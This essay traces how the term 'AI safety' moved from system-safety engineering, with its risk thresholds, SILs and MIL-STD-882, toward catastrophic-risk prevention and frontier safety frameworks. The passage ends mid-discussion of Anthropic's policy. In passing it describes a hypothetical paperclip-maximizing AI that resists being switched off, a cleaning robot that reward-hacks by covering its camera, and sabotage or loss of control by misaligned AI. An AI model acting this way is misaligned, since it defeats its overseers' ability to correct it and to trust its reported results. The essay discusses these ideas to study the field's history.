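# The Changing Meaning of "AI Safety": From System-Safety Engineering to Catastrophic-Risk Prevention

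## What safety means in system-safety engineering

Engineers call a system safe when the risk of harm from it, in a particular use, stays below an agreed level. The companies that build the most capable AI models now use "AI safety" mainly to mean preventing catastrophes, such as AI helping with weapons of mass destruction or AI that people can no longer control. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a paper from the policy research group AI Now Institute, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West (2025) argue that the newer usage has helped AI enter defense work without meeting the standards that "safety" once implied. They call this "safety revisionism".

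The older meaning of safety comes from system safety, the engineering discipline that identifies how a whole system can cause harm in use and reduces the risk to an accepted level. It developed in several industries at once after the Second World War. According to NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013), the Atomic Energy Commission was then involved in a public debate about nuclear power, civil aviation was trying to win over a skeptical public, chemical plants were growing larger and their products more lethal, and the US Department of Defense was developing ballistic missiles. The resulting methods differ considerably but use much the same basic vocabulary.

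### Harm, hazard and risk

Harm is injury or damage, such as a burned worker, a wrecked pump or a polluted river. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. Gasoline vapor in a closed garage is a hazard, and burns from an explosion are the harm. Engineers concentrate on hazards because they can ventilate the garage before the vapor ignites, but can do very little once an explosion has begun.

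Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. The simplest version multiplies the two. A fault with a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of killing one person and a fault with a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of killing a hundred both result in 0.001 expected deaths a year. This calculation doesn't settle whether a regulator should treat the two faults as equal, and some regulators have decided not to.

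No one can eliminate all risk from a working machine, so system-safety engineering needs a concept of tolerable risk. Khlaaf and Myers West take their definition of safety from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of standards, which defines it as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) give a near-identical definition as the dominant one in industry, though they note that safety scientists have others. They add that the acceptable level of risk depends on the sector and the application, and that choosing it involves a value judgment.

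Even after a risk is within the tolerable limit, the people responsible must keep reducing it until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. This principle is known as ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". For example, a second guard rail on a high platform is cheap and probably required, but rebuilding the plant so that nobody ever climbs the platform may not be required.

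### Why a reliable part can belong to an unsafe system

Reliability is the probability that a system or part does what it was specified to do, for a stated time and under stated conditions. Harm is not part of that definition. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, makes the best-known case for distinguishing safety from reliability. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) argues that safety is a property of a system, that engineers have to control it at that level, and that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

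Leveson describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if anything in the plant signaled a fault, the software should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. When a signal indicated low oil in a gearbox, the computer did exactly that. But catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the flow stayed too low. The reactor overheated, a relief valve lifted, and the contents were released into the atmosphere. No component had failed. More reliable software would not have prevented the accident, because the mistake was in the specification, which suited a plant running steadily but not one in the middle of adding catalyst.

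The opposite case is common on railways. Engineers design signals so that a broken wire or a lost power supply turns them red. A signal with bad wiring may go red every week, which makes it unreliable and delays trains, but the fault itself doesn't cause a collision.

Reliability still matters to safety. An aircraft at cruising height cannot stop safely as a train can at a red signal, so its safety depends largely on the reliability of its engines. *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?*, whose writer has more than thirty years in the reliability field, acknowledges that an operation can be reliable but unsafe, or safe but unreliable, and argues that the two are still correlated, though not directly. That seems right, and it is compatible with Leveson's point. Reliability helps where the specified behavior is itself safe and where stopping is dangerous.

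If safety is a property of the whole system, it also depends on the setting. The same valve may be harmless in a dairy and lethal in a chlorine plant, and an engineer cannot tell whether it is safe by inspecting the valve alone. Aviation regulators work on this basis. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration approves a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, and that there is no standard assessment for a "generic" vehicle.

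### How people set the threshold

Risk tolerance is the amount of risk a society or a person will bear. A risk threshold turns that tolerance into a level that an engineer can test a design against. Above that level someone must act, and below it the risk may be accepted.

Much of the early thinking on acceptable risk came from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer. Starr's 1969 paper *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* assumes that society had already found acceptable balances between benefit and accidental death through trial, error and correction, so an analyst could infer them from the historical record. Starr compared deaths per person per hour of exposure with the average yearly benefit per person. The paper's lasting result, as Quest Consultants' *Risk Acceptance Criteria or "How Safe is Safe Enough?"* summarizes it, is that people accept risks they choose at levels about 1,000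 times higher than risks imposed on them. The method's weakness is that people may have tolerated a risk because they did not know about it or had no say in it. Starr was partly aware of this, and warned that authorities and dogma can shape what the public accepts.

In *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, Starr (1981) proposed an upper bound on the risk from nuclear power of about 1 death per 10,000 people per year, reasoning that people normally accept about that much risk in routine living. He also proposed a much stricter design target of 10⁻⁸, or 1 death per 100 million people per year. (The paper's abstract converts this to 0.1 deaths a year per million people, and Khlaaf and Myers West repeat that figure, but 10⁻⁸ is 0.01 per million. A RAND survey from the following year also gives the target as 10⁻⁸, so the error is probably in the conversion.) Starr deliberately set the target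 far below the upper bound because engineers can only estimate a reactor's risk, and the estimate may be badly off. A plant designed to the target has room for a large error before its true risk exceeds the upper bound.

Starr also distinguished two ways of valuing harm. On an individual scale, each further day of disability for the same person counts as worse than the last, so one person disabled for a year is worse than 365 people disabled for a day each. A purely societal scale treats the two cases as equally bad. Later writers use "individual" and "societal" to describe two measures of risk. Individual risk is a single person's chance of dying in a year, and societal risk is the chance of an event that kills many people. A remote site with a few workers may expose each of them to a high individual risk while posing almost no societal risk.

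According to Khlaaf and Myers West, Starr thought that autocratic governments and military organizations rely too heavily on the societal scale, while democracies use a mixture. Starr also held that technologists in a democracy should only measure the risk and leave others to decide how much of it to accept.

In American nuclear regulation, such decisions came slowly. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a 1954 law required "adequate protection" of the public but did not define the phrase. For about two decades, regulators assumed that severe accidents could happen and required layers of defense against them. They never calculated how much risk remained, and no method for doing so existed until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979,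 the commission's advisory committee called for numerical goals, and in 1980 the committee drafted a trial set. The history describes setting these criteria as a "predominantly social and political task".

The committee's draft is a good specimen of what a threshold looks like in practice. Most of its rules came in pairs, an upper limit that no plant may exceed and a lower goal to aim for:

- For the person most exposed to a reactor site, the goal for early death from an accident was 1 in a million per year and the limit 5 in a million.
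- For society, the limit was 10 delayed cancer deaths for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity and the goal was under 2. The committee set these against an estimated 10 to 200 deaths from the pollution of a coal plant generating the same amount.
- Accidents that kill many people at once counted for somewhat more than the same number of deaths spread over many small accidents.
- Even a plant inside the limits had to make further improvements if they cost less than $1 million per delayed cancer death averted, or $5 million per early death.

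The last rule gives "reasonably practicable" a price, which most statements of the principle avoid doing.

Other experts proposed very different numbers for the same reactors. *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (Solomon and Nelson, 1982), the RAND survey, compared about 90 proposals. The tolerable frequency of a core melt ranged from 5 in 10 million to 4.5 in 1,000 per reactor per year, a 9,000-fold difference. Estimates of the actual frequency at the time fell between 4 and 8 in 10,000, so reactors already in operation would have failed some of the proposed criteria. Solomon and Nelson found that equally plausible arguments could support numbers orders of magnitude apart. They also doubted the value of Starr's pair of figures, since a 10,000-fold gap between goal and limit might cancel any benefit of having a number. The commission did adopt a final policy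 on safety goals in 1986, but the episode shows that engineers in the older discipline stated their thresholds openly and argued about them because they had no objective ones ready to apply.

### Safety integrity levels

A threshold for a whole plant does not tell an engineer how good one emergency shut-off has to be. Safety integrity levels, or SILs, fill that gap. They come from the family of standards around IEC 61508, which covers electronic and programmable safety systems. Each level sets how often a protective function may fail at the moment the plant needs it. Khlaaf and Myers West give these figures:

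| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Cuts the risk by a factor of | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 | Works at least 9 times in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 | Works at least 99 times in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 | Works at least 999 times in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 | Works at least 9,999 times in 10,000 |

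Suppose a pressure vessel without protection would burst once in ten years, and the maximum tolerable rate is once in 50,000 years. The shut-off must cut the risk by a factor of 5,000, so it may fail no more than once in 5,000 demands (0.02%), which is within the range for SIL 3.

These numbers are hard to prove by testing. Supporting a claim of 90% success with 95% confidence takes about 30 independent, realistic trials without a failure. At the same confidence level, a claim of 99% takes about 300 such trials, and the minimum for SIL 4 takes about 30,000. For the higher levels, engineers therefore rely heavily on analyzing the design and on using components whose behavior they already know well.

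A SIL measures the reliability of a safety function, such as how dependably a shut-off valve will close once pressure rises. A high SIL does not help if nobody foresaw the hazard, or if closing the valve is the wrong response, as freezing the controls was in the English reactor.

### The US military standard

The US military's system-safety standard is MIL-STD-882. Document Center's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882*, dates the first edition to July 15, 1969, and gives its length as 22 pages. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) introduced the current edition, revision E, and Change 1 amended it on September 27, 2023. The catalogue entry for the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists the amended version as active, at 106 pages.

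The 2012 text divides the work into eight elements. After writing down its approach, a program goes through the following steps.

To identify hazards, analysts examine the system's hardware, software, interfaces with people, and intended use and environment, from design to disposal. They have to consider effects on the public as well as on military personnel. Each hazard goes into a tracking system that both the contractor and the government can see.

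**Rate severity and probability.** Severity has four categories. The top one, "catastrophic", begins at a single death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of $10 million, and nothing sits above it. Probability runs from "frequent" to "improbable", generally taken as less than one in a million, with a further level for hazards that the designers have eliminated. The two ratings together give a risk level:

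| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A hazard that could kill someone is never rated "low", however improbable it is. Engineers can remove a hazard from the table only by eliminating it, and training or protective equipment does not count as elimination.

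**Mitigate.** The first choice is a design that removes the hazard altogether. Failing that, engineers alter the design to reduce the risk, then add protective features, then warning devices. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and programs should avoid relying on them alone for the two highest severity categories. The program then has to check that each measure is in place and that it works. (Defense engineers group such checks under TEVV, for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Some fields also require a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a given use.)

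An authorized official must formally accept the remaining risk before people, equipment or the environment are exposed to a known hazard. For serious and high risks, a user representative must also agree. The program keeps tracking hazards after the system enters service.

Analysts treat software separately. They rate how much autonomy and control a software function has, then combine that rating with the severity of the possible accident to decide how rigorously to analyze and test the function.

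Two features of the standard matter for a comparison with AI. First, it defines acceptable risk as the risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept, within the limits of operational effectiveness, time and cost. This definition is nearly circular, and it allows an official to accept a high risk. The procedure guarantees that someone has listed the hazard, rated it, tried to reduce it and recorded who made the decision. Second, the standard concerns accidents, which it calls mishaps and defines by unintentional harm. A missile exploding on its rack is a mishap, unlike the death of an enemy soldier it was aimed at. On a plain reading, an unintended civilian death would also count as a mishap.

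### Which harms counted

Fearnley and Habli write that the discipline traditionally protects human health, property and the environment. Harm to health meant mostly bodily injury and death, along with severe psychological injury. Engineers also studied mental overload because, for example, a pilot slowed or distracted by a crowded cockpit display can cause a crash. Property covered equipment and infrastructure. Environmental damage became more important over time, particularly in transport and energy. NASA includes the loss of a mission too, so losing a probe on its way to Mars is a safety loss even though nobody is hurt.

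This list did not include injustice to whole groups of people, milder effects on mental wellbeing, or human extinction. Fearnley and Habli attribute this partly to the machines of the time, which did a limited job in one place and could harm only a limited number of people in a limited number of ways. A safety engineer reviewing a bank's computers in 1980 would have checked the wiring and the fire suppression system, but would probably not have recorded as a hazard that the lending program rejected applicants from one side of town.

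## How the meaning of "AI safety" has changed since 2000

By the early 2000s, engineers had long been checking the software in aircraft and industrial plants, while a few writers and philosophers worried about machines that might one day outthink everyone. AI safety drew on both, but the name probably owes more to the philosophers than to the engineers. The idea that engineers invented the term and people worried about human extinction took it over therefore doesn't fit the record very well.

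### The engineers and the Singularity Institute

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) places the roots of the field in engineering. It describes research on safe AI as a continuation of the safety research that followed each earlier major technology, from aircraft structures and medicines to computer networks. Researchers had, for example, formally verified the American system for preventing mid-air collisions, proving mathematically that its design meets its specification. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) calls this work impressive, but adds that the people behind it had not done much with modern machine learning, where such proofs are often infeasible. A machine-learning program derives its rules from examples, so usually nobody has written a full specification to verify it against.

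The philosophers' line begins with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) reports that the institute at first meant to build an advanced AI itself. Yudkowsky expected that the first AI able to rewrite and improve itself could gain nearly absolute physical power, so the outcome would depend on whether it was benevolent. He called a benevolent one "Friendly AI". The institute later stopped trying to hasten advanced AI and concentrated on its dangers, and in 2012 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

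Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, gave the best-known illustration. In it, a superintelligent system with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory. Capping the goal at one million paperclips doesn't help. The system can never be completely certain that it has made a million, so it has a reason to keep counting them and to turn the planet into a machine for doing so. It also has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, since it could then make no more paperclips.

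Leveson's reactor went wrong in a similar way, because its software followed a faulty specification. But a reactor engineer can inspect a particular plant and learn from past accidents. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about machines that nobody had built, so they had no failure rates to estimate or operating conditions to study. They reasoned from what an ideally rational agent would do, which is a sensible way to look for dangers but not to estimate how likely they are.

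### Did Roman Yampolskiy coin the term?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, combined the two lines of work in a paper presented in 2011 and published in 2013. *Artificial intelligence safety engineering* argues against machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that make moral decisions, and instead proposes "a new science of safety engineering" for intelligent agents. It challenges researchers to develop systems that can prove they are safe even under recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself.

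The demand for a proof comes from engineering, while the self-improving machine comes from the Singularity Institute. The combination is much harder than verifying a collision-avoidance system, because a proof about the first version has to hold for later versions that no person designed. It is also more ambitious than the usual practice in system safety, which accepts that some risk always remains and argues about how much to tolerate. Yampolskiy soon had a co-author from the institute itself. Yampolskiy and Fox, in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, repeat the proposal for AI with general abilities, and they ask for systems with "human-friendly values", which is close to Yudkowsky's vocabulary. (Joshua Fox was a research associate there.)

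The Lifeboat Foundation's *2025 Guardian Award Winner coined the term “AI safety”* (2025) credits the 2011 paper with inventing the phrase. A prize announcement is weak evidence for this, and the foundation doesn't compare the paper with anything earlier. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2017) credits Yampolskiy with the narrower concept of "AI safety *engineering*". Yampolskiy has also claimed to have named a field by that name, while pointing to concrete work in it going back to 1998. The narrower claim holds up. It is hard to establish whether anyone used the phrase "AI safety" before 2011, because people could easily have combined two such common words in conversation or on a web forum without meaning to name anything.

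The worry is older. Amodei and colleagues cite a paper, published more than twenty years before theirs, that asked researchers to formalize Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot must not harm a human.

### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016, gave "AI safety" a technical research agenda. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, wrote it with five other researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. It concerns accidents, which they define as unintended harmful behavior that can arise from poor design of an AI system. The paper notes that "AI safety" was already a common public name for reducing the risk of such accidents.

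The running example is a fictional robot that cleans an office. Much of the paper assumes reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The robot illustrates five problems:

- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way, and the reward covers cleaning only.
- **Reward hacking.** If the robot earns its reward for seeing no mess, it may switch off its own camera or cover the mess with something opaque.
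- **Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away candy wrappers but keep a stray cellphone. Asking people whether they have lost anything would settle each case, but it can't ask every time.
- **Safe exploration.** Trying out new mopping strategies is useful, but the robot must not learn about electrical outlets by putting a wet mop in one.
- **Distributional shift.** Harsh cleaning materials that worked on a factory floor may do a lot of harm in an office.

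Side effects show how hard it is to find general solutions to these problems. A designer could subtract points for breaking the vase, but an office contains many other things to break. A broader penalty would apply to any change in the surroundings, measured as the distance *d*(*sᵢ*, *s₀*) between the present state of the room *sᵢ* and its state at the start *s₀*. A robot trained this way would resist every change, including changes that people make. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define, because suddenly going limp would be a drastic action for a robot carrying a heavy box.

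Distributional shift is the closest of the five problems to ordinary reliability. It occurs when a model is used on data that differ from the data it learned from. Amodei and colleagues want the model to perform well on the new data often, and to recognize when it does not. They worry about a medical classifier that gives a wrong diagnosis so confidently that no person checks it, and about an automated controller that overloads a power grid because it wrongly concludes that a region is short of electricity.

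A safety engineer would recognize this subject. The paper's definition of an accident resembles the US military standard's definition of a mishap, which also requires that the harm be unintended. But the paper does not propose a tolerable level of risk, and it attributes accidents mainly to the model's objective and training, with much less about the organization that uses the machine. It also treats systems that only make recommendations to people as having fairly limited potential for harm, which a safety engineer would want to check case by case.

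The definition also excludes malicious use. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists abuse of AI systems as a related topic, along with privacy, fairness and security. An AI system helping a terrorist make a pathogen would therefore not have counted as an accident under the 2016 definition, although developers have since put such help near the top of their safety concerns.

### Krueger's account of 2015

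David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who was a founding research director at the UK government's AI safety institute, gives a less flattering history of the phrase in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*. Krueger writes that people worried about existential risk (human extinction or something comparable) adopted "AI safety" around 2015. In Krueger's view, they wanted to make their work look legitimate by grouping it with work such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Krueger's example is *Concrete Problems*.

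The tactic worked, but it also diluted the phrase "AI safety". At the institute, the other research director, Yarin Gal, used the title "AI safety researcher" but not "AI existential safety researcher". According to Krueger, some people popularized "AI existential safety" to counter this dilution, and others moved to "alignment". Krueger's 2021 doctoral thesis described "AI safety" as the usual name, until recently, for technical work on existential risk. Krueger thinks the phrase has since become shorthand for that work again, while also covering a larger set of concerns.

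Krueger took part in the events and has no obvious reason to invent a motive that makes colleagues look calculating, but presents the motive as a personal view and cites no letters or minutes from 2015. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes Krueger as saying that academics long considered work on existential risk very fringe. That would explain why someone wanted a more respectable name, but it also comes from Krueger, so it is not independent evidence.

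*Concrete Problems* is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. Amodei and colleagues write that one "need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively, and that doing so can lead to needless speculation. They also expect their five problems to matter more as AI grows more capable, and their work to help with both short-term and long-term risks. Someone disguising a concern about extinction to get it into a respectable journal might write this, but so might someone who thought that a robot knocking over a vase and a runaway paperclip factory were small and large versions of one problem. I.J. Good's much older worry about keeping an "ultraintelligent" machine under control can be put in the same terms.

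By 2021, at least some writers had dropped smaller-scale failures from their definition of "AI safety". *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) defines it as a field about the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence, and names *Concrete Problems* as its landmark paper. Yampolskiy, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, had earlier used the term more broadly. His *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) applies it to the failures of ordinary, narrow AI as well as those of a future superintelligence.

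Krueger's history and that of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh are more compatible than they seem, because Krueger explains why a particular community adopted the name "AI safety", while Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh explain where the field's problems and methods came from. The field could have inherited its methods from engineers even if that community chose the name to sound more like engineers.

### What 383 papers can show

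Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh support their position with a systematic review. They searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed work, for papers whose title, abstract or keywords combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". Further search terms covered the stages of a system's life, from design to removal. They found 2,666 papers this way and 117 more by following citations from 11 influential papers, including *Concrete Problems*. After reading the abstracts and then the full texts, they kept 383, about one in seven. They excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, were not clearly motivated by a need for safe AI, or applied only to one very specific domain.

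Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh then sorted the papers by the kind of risk each addressed. The most common of the eight types was noise and outliers, which covers models that fail when their data is mislabeled, corrupted or unusual. Lack of monitoring came second and system misspecification third. The least common was "undesirable behavior", which includes papers on AI that tampers with its own reward or resists correction, and the few papers directly about existential risk. They conclude that AI safety is broad and continuous with older engineering, and that public discussion has misleadingly narrowed it.

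The search biases the result in that direction because the word "robust" brings up papers on noise and outliers. A statistician's paper on a classifier that is "robust" to mislabeled data will appear in the results, and could pass the later screening, even if the statistician never described the work as AI safety.

The review leaves out many of the places where existential-risk research appears. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they excluded LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites central to that community, and most preprints (papers posted before or without peer review), which is how AI companies often publish their research. Following citations recovered some influential preprints but not all of them. The review therefore establishes that a large engineering-like literature on AI exists, but not that existential risk is a small part of the field, because its search undercounts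 existential-risk research.

The review's search ended on November 1, 2023, the day the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, so its results can't reflect any effect of the summit on research.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes a community that the review did not examine. It is an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and it grew from the early 2000s around existential risk, effective altruism (a movement for using money and careers to do the most good) and longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the far future). The paper examines the community's web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions, which reinforce each other. For example, a student might read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, take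 career advice, join a company that builds language models, and read safety papers on the same forums. Funding also helped the community grow, especially in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to its causes through a fund linked to his exchange, FTX. The fund dissolved after FTX went bankrupt.

Ahmed and colleagues find that people in AI safety generally want to prevent catastrophic long-term events. This finding partly reflects their choice to study the community that holds these ideas and leave out parallel communities. Their study explains well how a narrow meaning can spread through companies and government offices, but neither it nor the review measures how many people who say "AI safety" belong to that community.

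### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli see the change as concept creep rather than a takeover or a narrowing. They borrow the idea from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who argued in 2016 that words for harm tend to cover more and more over time. For example, "bullying" once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. Its meaning spread vertically to milder acts, such as single or unintentional ones, and horizontally to new kinds of behavior, such as shunning a colleague or sending abuse online.

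According to Fearnley and Habli, the meaning of "safety" has also expanded horizontally, to new kinds of harm, and vertically, to milder ones. The new kinds include existential risk and systemic injustice, such as hiring software that disadvantages one racial group. The milder harms include effects on mental wellbeing well short of trauma, such as loneliness or dependence on a chatbot. They cite an experiment in which more than a third of simulated or studied conversations with character-based chatbots ended in a worse mental state, and proposals to add hate speech and emotional wellbeing to safety tests. They think the main cause of the expansion is the technology, since chatbots can affect users' emotions in ways that a reactor control system can't.

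On this account, the meaning of "safety" has widened but still includes burns and broken bones. Fearnley and Habli don't decide whether that is progress. A broader meaning encourages people to look for harms that older checklists missed, and it may force developers to state which harms a safety case covers. But it also starts disputes over whose harms count, and the word gives no guidance if it covers everything. Fearnley and Habli quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asks readers to imagine the US workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and find new jobs for laid-off workers.

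Fearnley and Habli's account depends heavily on its starting point. They measure AI safety against the definition used in industrial safety, which makes existential risk an addition. For someone who starts from the Singularity Institute in 2000, extinction was there from the beginning, and crashing cars, biased software and lonely chatbot users came later. The term has widened from either starting point, so their conclusion holds, but it doesn't follow that catastrophe was a late arrival in *AI* safety, as opposed to safety in general. Their evidence is also a collection of telling examples, with no count of how often people used the term in each sense.

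### From Bletchley to the International AI Safety Report

Official documents from the past few years mostly support the view that the meaning of "AI safety" has widened, but they vary considerably in how much they emphasize ordinary malfunctions.

The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights used "safety" in a sense close to the engineering one. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) describes it as calling for "safe and effective" systems, independent audits and protection against discrimination, and as dealing with harm under normal operating conditions. After ChatGPT came out, attention shifted to more capable models. In July 2023, Lazar and Nelson's *AI safety on whose terms?* objected that governments were turning to AI safety research for answers although its prevailing technical agenda was inadequate, and that companies were investing in it while cutting the teams that handled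 harms from existing products.

The discussion paper for the Bletchley summit in November 2023 divided the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Fearnley and Habli note that the societal harms included bias and disruption of the labor market, so the paper already covered more than extinction. But it had no separate category for systems that simply do their jobs badly. John Tasioulas, who directs an institute for AI ethics at Oxford, remarked that the summit's even broader declaration stretched safety from threats to life and limb to human rights and the United Nations' development goals. Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, asked whether explicit deepfakes made by an abusive partner were not "existential" for the woman in them.

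Outside government, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had proposed a definition in 2023 that began with accidents caused by system failures, such as a self-driving car crash. It also covered misuse, damage to social institutions, and bad practices further up the supply chain, such as poor working conditions. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes several definitions, including one from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that describes research into unintended behavior, aimed at making machine-learning systems "work safely and reliably".

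Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at Bletchley, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Its first full edition, in January 2025, gave malfunctions their own category, alongside malicious use and systemic risks. Malfunctions included unreliable products, bias and loss of control. The February 2026 edition kept the three categories and discussed reliability and loss of control under malfunctions. Krueger points to the report's table of contents as a sign that "AI safety" still covers more than existential risk.

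Grouping loss of control with unreliable products treats an AI that escapes human control as an extreme case of a machine not doing what people built it to do, much as *Concrete Problems* did with its robot. The term "reliability" has therefore remained in official use. But these documents don't quantify reliability, as a safety integrity level would, or specify how unreliable a system may be before someone has to stop using it.

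Governments have meanwhile become less fond of the word "safety" itself, and Britain's AI Safety Institute is now the AI Security Institute.

### Narrower, wider or split?

There is also evidence that AI ethics and AI safety researchers form separate communities. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recounts how the computer scientist Scott Aaronson joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on safety. Until a few months before joining, Aaronson had believed that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing. He then learned that the two communities "despise each other".

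In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2026) tried to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, filtered them using lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and then checked the results with a language model. Of the 6,442 papers left, 45% matched only safety terms, 46% only ethics terms, and under 10% both. Among co-authors, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics, and 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two communities.

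The split is probably real but less clean than the headline figure suggests. The author network included only people with at least two papers, and Roytburg and Miller classified 51% of them as having a mixed record. More important for the history of the term, they count robustness as safety. The split is therefore between safety and research on fairness and accountability, not between people worried about extinction and people worried about unreliable classifiers, who may well be in the same half of the data.

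The evidence that the meaning of "AI safety" has narrowed comes mainly from how people close to existential-risk research define their own field, as in Krueger's thesis, the 2021 guide to AI failures and the study by Ahmed and colleagues. Official documents and the examples of concept creep suggest that the meaning has widened, while the co-authorship data suggest a split between communities. The review of 383 papers doesn't strongly support any of these accounts because it didn't track how the phrase was used, but it makes it hard to argue that researchers stopped working on ordinary failures once others began talking about extinction.

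## What frontier developers and recent laws count as safety

Official reports on AI safety still cover unreliable products, but the policies companies use to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, which developers call frontier safety frameworks, mostly do not. These frameworks address severe risks from a company's most capable models. Most rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards.

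### Three frameworks

Anthropic adopted the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. All three have since rewritten their frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, in effect since July 8. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is at version 2, but Constantin reported in August that a replacement was coming, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April.

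| | Harms covered | Test for including a harm | When a model reaches a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and AI that automates research in sensitive fields | It is among the most severe potential harms of advanced AI (no figure given) | Anthropic reports on the risk and its safeguards, and its executives decide whether to proceed |
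| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself | Five criteria, including thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "High" requires safeguards before release, and "Critical" requires them during development too |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and misalignment together with automated AI research | The ability could cause severe harm if nobody added safeguards | Google DeepMind carries out a plan, prepared in advance, to reduce the risk |

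(CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

OpenAI's test is the most explicit. A capability becomes a "Tracked Category" only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria. The capability must be measurable with tests and have a plausible path to causing the harm. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021. The harm must also be immediate or have no feasible remedy.

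Suppose a hospital uses a model to suggest drug doses, and the model sometimes misreads a patient's weight. The harm is plausible, and the hospital could measure the error rate. But the harm isn't new, because doctors and older software already make dosing mistakes. A hospital that notices the errors can also stop using the model, and even several dozen deaths would be far below OpenAI's figure. The dosing model fails at least two of the five criteria, and probably three.

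The lists are also narrower than the abbreviation CBRN suggests. Anthropic's current weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological weapons in a secondary list of "Research Categories", partly because much of the relevant information is classified. It also prioritizes biological tests and uses their results to judge chemical risk.

The frameworks differ in how firmly they bind the company. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, says the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level of capability. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped that approach. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and writes that it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its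 own. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe.

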